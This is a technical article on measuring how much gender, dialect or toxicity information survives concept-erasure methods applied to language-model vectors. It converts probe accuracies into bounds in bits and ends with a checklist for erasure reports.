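Simai and colleagues tested gender erasure on Bias in Bios, where 53.7% of the biographies are about men. Their method trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder turns a language model's vector into a code of 512 numbers, which is the erased representation. The decoder reconstructs the original vector from the code and the person's gender, so the code does not need to contain gender. Training penalises both reconstruction error and statistical dependence between the code and gender.

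To measure what remained, they trained a neural network with five hidden layers to predict gender from the code. They did this three times and kept the highest accuracy. Another network predicted the person's profession, which the method should preserve.

With these class shares, H(C) = h(0.463) = 0.996 bits. For two classes, the fixed-prior bound is the same as Fano's, so the vectors carry at least 0.996 − h(e) bits about gender. The last column of the table gives 0.996 − 2e, the Hellman–Raviv limit with the probe's error in place of the Bayes error.

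| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Lower bound (bits) | Upper figure if the probe were optimal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 0.006 | 0.116 |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 0.010 | 0.136 |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 0.015 | 0.156 |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 0.045 | 0.256 |

The experiment gives only lower bounds, because nobody has shown that these probes were optimal. The true amounts could be anywhere between those bounds and the full 0.996 bits.

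Assuming an even split would give 0.010 and 0.12 bits for BERT. The first figure is 0.004 bits too high, which is more than a third of its value.

Rounding matters about as much. Simai and colleagues give the BERT accuracy as "around 56%". If the exact value is between 55.5% and 56.5%, the lower bound is between 0.005 and 0.008 bits. Sampling error is smaller. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026), another paper on erasure, reports 98,344 test biographies in the dataset's standard split. For a test set of that size, the one-sided 95% margin is a quarter of a percentage point.

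The BERT result, which Simai and colleagues call approximately random chance, is 2.3 points above the majority share of 53.7%. Even if the best possible classifier scored exactly 53.7%, up to 0.070 bits of concept information could remain, because the classes are not quite equal.

### Equal gaps, unequal information

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, repeatedly retrains an encoder to reduce a kernel-based measure of dependence between the vectors and the concept. Before erasure, a probe could predict gender from BERT's vectors with 99.4% accuracy, so the vectors contained at least 0.943 of the 0.996 bits of information about gender. Erasure continues until the best accuracy in ten probe runs is close to the majority gender's share of the data. The lower bound is then about zero, regardless of how much information about gender the vectors still contain.

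They also report how far the best earlier method stayed above the majority share on three datasets, using BERT fine-tuned for each task. Two of the datasets contain tweets labelled by dialect, as a stand-in for race. The task in DIAL-Mention is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, and the task in DIAL-Sentiment is to predict whether it is happy or sad.

| Dataset | Majority share | Gap (points) | Probe accuracy | Lower bound (bits) |
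|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention | 50% | 12 | 62% | 0.042 |
| DIAL-Sentiment | 63.1% | 13 | 76.1% | 0.156 |
| Bias in Bios | 53.7% | 14 | 67.7% | 0.088 |

Although the accuracy gaps are nearly the same, the guaranteed information differs almost fourfold. Bias in Bios has the widest gap but only the second-highest bound. The binary entropy curve gets steeper away from one half, so a point of accuracy corresponds to more bits when the majority share is high. A reader comparing erasure across datasets should first convert each accuracy to bits using that dataset's class frequencies.

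Even on one dataset, methods with equal probe accuracy may retain different amounts of information about the concept. At a gender accuracy of about 56% on BERT, Simai and colleagues' method keeps a profession accuracy of 74%, while Obliviator keeps 56%, or 61% if it may use profession labels. All three results give the same lower bound of 0.006 bits about gender, so the comparison shows which method preserves more profession accuracy at equal gender accuracy, but not at equal gender information.

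### The same vectors under different probes

Simai and colleagues also probed their erased vectors with a four-layer network, a support vector machine (SVM) with a curved decision boundary, and a nearest-neighbour vote. The table lists each accuracy with the lower bound it implies, without allowing for sampling error.

| Probe | Bias in Bios | DIAL-Mention | DIAL-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 55.6% (0.005 bits) | 52.9% (0.002 bits) | 64.1% (0.008 bits) |
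| SVM | 54.3% (0.001 bits) | 56.0% (0.010 bits) | 63.8% (0.006 bits) |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% (0.009 bits) | 57.3% (0.015 bits) | 62.4% (0 bits) |

Nearest neighbours do best on two of the three datasets and worst on the third, where they score below the majority share. On DIAL-Mention, the choice of probe changes the guaranteed information by a factor of six. The largest bound in each column is the one to use, after the usual correction for trying several probes.

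The nearest-neighbour result also suggests a better-founded upper limit than those in the first table. With unlimited training data, a vote among several neighbours is at least as accurate as the single nearest neighbour, so the earlier limit based on the nearest-neighbour error applies. An error of 43.2% would then limit the gender information to 0.996 − 2 × 0.432 = 0.132 bits, even if better classifiers exist. But the standard split has only about 256,000 training biographies, which may be far too few for codes of 512 numbers, so the true limit may be higher.

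Akbari and colleagues describe a much larger disagreement between probes. In one experiment they replaced their repeated procedure with a single deep encoder. Neural-network probes on its output performed at chance, and anyone using only those probes would have reported complete erasure. But an SVM reached about 80% accuracy, which guarantees at least 0.274 bits of remaining information. After they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural networks, the networks did about as well as the SVM. They concluded that the first networks had failed because they were hard to train.

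Linear erasure has this weakness by design. *LEACE*, a widely used linear method, changes the vectors so that every class has the same average. According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), equal averages are what it takes to prevent a linear classifier from detecting a concept. The earlier example, where the concept is whether two coordinates are equal, already meets this condition because both classes average to (0, 0). LEACE would leave those vectors unchanged, so after erasure logistic regression would guarantee zero bits, while a suitable nonlinear probe would guarantee the full bit. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) notes more generally that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after linear erasure.

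Simai and colleagues' toxicity experiments provide a measured example, using vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B and equally common classes. One of the methods they compared, MiMiC, is a linear map plus a shift that matches the mean and covariance of one class to those of the other. Newly trained probes recovered toxicity with 71.3% accuracy from MiMiC's output and with 84.9% accuracy after the map's inverse was applied to that output.

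The first accuracy guarantees at least 0.135 bits and the second at least 0.388. The published map can be inverted, so it loses no information, and its output must also have contained at least 0.388 bits. The inverse is linear apart from a shift, so the first layer of a neural network can represent it exactly. The probes could therefore have reached 84.9% without the map being inverted for them, but training did not find that solution.

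### Zero information in theory, accuracy in experiments

*MUtE* and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* define perfect erasure as zero mutual information, as Simai and colleagues do. The experiments in all three papers test it mainly with classifiers.

Saillenfest stops the erasure procedure when a validation probe's accuracy levels off at the majority-class share. Test accuracy for gender is then 53.2%, slightly below the 53.7% that a constant guess achieves, so the lower bound on the remaining gender information is zero. The true value is probably above zero because of how the method works. It predicts each vector's gender, then applies a transformation fitted to that gender, and Saillenfest shows that wrong predictions prevent the two classes from matching exactly.

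*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* describes cases where the information is zero by construction, so no probe is needed. Suppose women's biographies produce only the vectors x₁ and x₂, and men's only x₃ and x₄. If x₁ makes up the same share of the women's vectors as x₃ does of the men's, a method can map x₁ and x₃ to one point and x₂ and x₄ to another. Each point is then equally likely for women and men, so it carries no information about gender, but the two vectors within each group remain distinguishable.

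This argument gives an upper bound if the frequencies are right. If x₁ made up 70% of the women's vectors but x₃ only 60% of the men's, the merged points would carry 0.008 bits about gender in a balanced population, and the best guess would be right 55% of the time. For real data, the paper has to estimate the distributions from a finite sample, so the guarantee no longer holds. It then measures the remaining information with a classifier, which gives a lower bound.

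Simai and colleagues also tested for independence directly, which most others did not. They used HSIC, the kernel-based measure that their training penalises. With a suitable kernel, its population value is zero only if the vectors and the concept are independent. They computed HSIC on held-out data, then recomputed it 500 times with shuffled labels to see how large it gets by chance. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples at a 5% significance level, so about one of the 20 tests should reject independence by chance even if it holds.

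| Examples per sample | DIAL-Mention: rejections out of 20 | DIAL-Sentiment: rejections out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 10 |

The probability of ten or more rejections by chance is about one in a hundred million, so some information about dialect remains in both datasets. On DIAL-Sentiment, the permutation test detected this dependence even though no probe in the earlier table had an accuracy more than a percentage point above the majority share.

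Simai and colleagues report that HSIC fell at least 84-fold on DIAL-Mention and 67-fold on DIAL-Sentiment, compared with the original BERT vectors. They also prove that no formula can convert HSIC into mutual information, so these reductions can't be used to calculate how many bits remain. Multiplying every vector by a small nonzero number leaves the mutual information unchanged, because the scaling can be undone, but it pushes HSIC towards zero if the kernel stays fixed.

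### Fano's inequality for information that should stay

Simai and colleagues use Fano's inequality to show that their method preserves information. The inequality suits this purpose because showing preservation requires a lower bound on information, which the inequality provides.

Let U stand for everything in the original vector except the concept C, which here is gender. The analysis assumes that U is independent of C and takes one of K values, any two of which are at least a distance Δ apart. It also assumes that, for a fixed gender, moving the vector by some distance moves the recovered U by at most L times that distance. If the decoder's mean squared reconstruction error is ε, the mean squared error of the recovered U is therefore at most L²ε.

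The next step rounds the recovered value to the nearest possible U. This can go wrong only if the recovered value is at least Δ/2 from the true one. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average, the probability of that is at most

q = 4L²ε/Δ².

Fano's inequality turns this error rate into

I(U;Z|C) ≥ H(U) − h(q) − q log(K − 1).

The amount subtracted grows with q only up to 1 − 1/K, so the paper caps q at that value. For example, if U has 1,000 equally likely values, L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.0025, then q = 0.01 and the code keeps at least 9.97 − 0.08 − 0.10 = 9.79 bits, or 98% of the total.

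A poorly trained decoder makes this bound smaller but leaves it valid. The bound also doesn't require the code to be independent of gender. But L and Δ are unknown for real language-model vectors, so we can't calculate the bound for the BERT result.

The profession probe is 74% accurate on BERT's erased vectors, and the most common profession, professor, accounts for about 30% of biographies. Using only that class's frequency, the lower bound on the information about profession left in the vectors is 0.74 × log(1/0.3) − h(0.26) = 0.46 bits. Using the frequencies of all 28 professions would give a higher bound.

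Preserving other information can also make it impossible to erase a concept completely. In the toxicity experiment, Simai and colleagues sorted the prompts into 20 topics and found that the topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy. By Fano's inequality, the topic carries at least 0.14 bits about toxicity. Any representation that determines the topic must therefore carry at least 0.14 bits too, whatever the erasure method. Their theory avoids this conflict by assuming that U and C are independent, which they call an idealized assumption.

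### From bits back to accuracy

Suppose something other than a probe guarantees that the vectors carry at most δ bits about a balanced binary concept. Fano's inequality then gives 1 − h(e) ≤ δ for every attacker. For an accuracy of ½ + γ, the left-hand side is at least (2/ln 2) γ², the first term of the series given earlier. Solving for γ gives

accuracy ≤ ½ + √(δ ln 2 / 2).

This is a special case of Pinsker's inequality, which bounds how far apart two distributions can be when their relative entropy is small. Solving 1 − h(e) = δ exactly gives a slightly lower limit.

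| Information at most (bits) | Highest accuracy, simple formula | Highest accuracy, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.01 | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| 0.05 | 63.2% | 63.1% |
| 0.12 | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.20 | 76.3% | 75.7% |
| 0.50 | 91.6% | 89.0% |

If the classes are unequal, the condition is h(e) ≥ H(C) − δ. In Bias in Bios, a guarantee of at most 0.01 bits would still allow an accuracy of up to 56.9%, partly because always guessing "man" gives 53.7%.

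Converting an accuracy limit into bits and back can make it much looser. Suppose we know that no classifier can exceed 56% accuracy on a balanced concept. The Hellman–Raviv bound would limit the information to 0.12 bits, which the table would convert to an accuracy limit of 70%. The limit rises by 14 points because the two conversions have different worst cases. In the first, the vectors reveal the class for 12% of people, and in the second, they give everyone odds of about 70 to 30. A researcher who knows the best possible accuracy should therefore report it directly.

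The error is less obvious when converting accuracy into bits and back. A probe with 56% accuracy implies that at least 0.010 bits remain. If a reader treats this minimum as the total, the bound appears to limit every attacker to 56%, which is just the probe's own accuracy. On DIAL-Mention, the same mistake would turn the four-layer network's accuracy into a ceiling of 52.9%, which both of the other probes exceed.

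A system's design can set a true upper limit on the information. Suppose a service releases a person's vector 1% of the time and a blank otherwise, choosing at random without regard to gender. The output then carries at most 0.01 bits about gender, however revealing the vectors are. Converted to accuracy, this limits any attacker to 55.9% in a balanced population. A direct calculation gives 50.5%, so the conversion is loose here too. Work on differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, provides limits of this kind in a more useful form. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* uses such a limit to derive how often an attacker can succeed.

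### Several vectors from the same person

If an attacker can make only one guess from one vector, the best possible accuracy fully describes the risk. Bits become more useful if the attacker can collect many vectors from the same person, such as one for each message that person writes.

Suppose two representations of a balanced binary concept both allow a best accuracy of 56%. In the first, every vector favors one class by 56 to 44, which gives 0.010 bits per vector. In the second, 12% of vectors reveal the class and the rest carry no information about it, which gives 0.12 bits per vector. If the vectors from one person are independent given the class, an attacker can take a majority vote with the first representation, or wait for a vector that reveals the class with the second.

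| Vectors per person | Accuracy, first representation | Accuracy, second representation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 11 | 66% | 88% |
| 31 | 75% | 99% |
| 101 | 89% | over 99.9% |

In both cases the error falls exponentially. Hellman and Raviv's 1970 paper compares their bound with the Chernoff bound, which describes this decline. For two equally common classes, the Bayes error is half the sum, over all possible vectors, of the smaller of the two class-conditional probabilities. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. With n independent vectors, the sum of these square roots factors into n equal terms, so

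e* ≤ ½ρⁿ, where ρ = Σ √(P(z|woman) P(z|man)).

ρ is 2√(0.44 × 0.56) = 0.993 for the first representation and 0.88 for the second, where the bound is exact. The attacker needs about 370 vectors to reach 99% accuracy with the first representation and 31 with the second.

A limit in bits covers this situation because, under the same independence assumption, n vectors carry at most n times as much information as one. If each carries at most 0.0104 bits, as in the first representation, eleven carry at most 0.115 bits, and no attacker can exceed 70% accuracy. The actual accuracy is 66%. Knowing only that the best accuracy from a single vector is 56% would not rule out the 88% in the table.

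The assumption can fail in either direction. Eleven copies of the same vector reveal no more than one copy does. But two vectors may each carry zero bits about the class and together reveal it, for instance if the class depends on whether their first coordinates match. The BERT and GPT-2 codes of one biography come from the same text, so adding their separate limits would not give a valid limit for the pair.

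### What a report should state

An erasure report needs the following details if readers are to convert its results correctly:

- **Population:** the class frequencies, the number of classes, and the number of test examples, with a note if they are not independent.
- **Vectors:** exactly which ones the probes saw, and whether an attacker who knows the method could invert it.
- **Probes:** every family and setting tried, how many runs each had, and which data served to choose the winner.
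- **Results:** accuracy to at least one decimal place, accuracy for each class, and the held-out cross-entropy.
- **Lower bound:** the guaranteed bits after allowing for sampling error and the number of probes, with the formula.
- **Upper bound:** the argument that supports it, such as noise built into the system or a known distribution. If there is none, the report should say so.
- **Exposure:** how many vectors per person the claim covers.

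The nearest-neighbour probe on Bias in Bios was 56.8% accurate, while a constant guess would be right 53.7% of the time. If the test set was the standard one, then after correcting for the 15 probe runs that Simai and colleagues describe, the erased vectors carry at least 0.008 bits of information about gender. The experiment does not rule out any higher amount, up to the 0.996 bits that the label contains.
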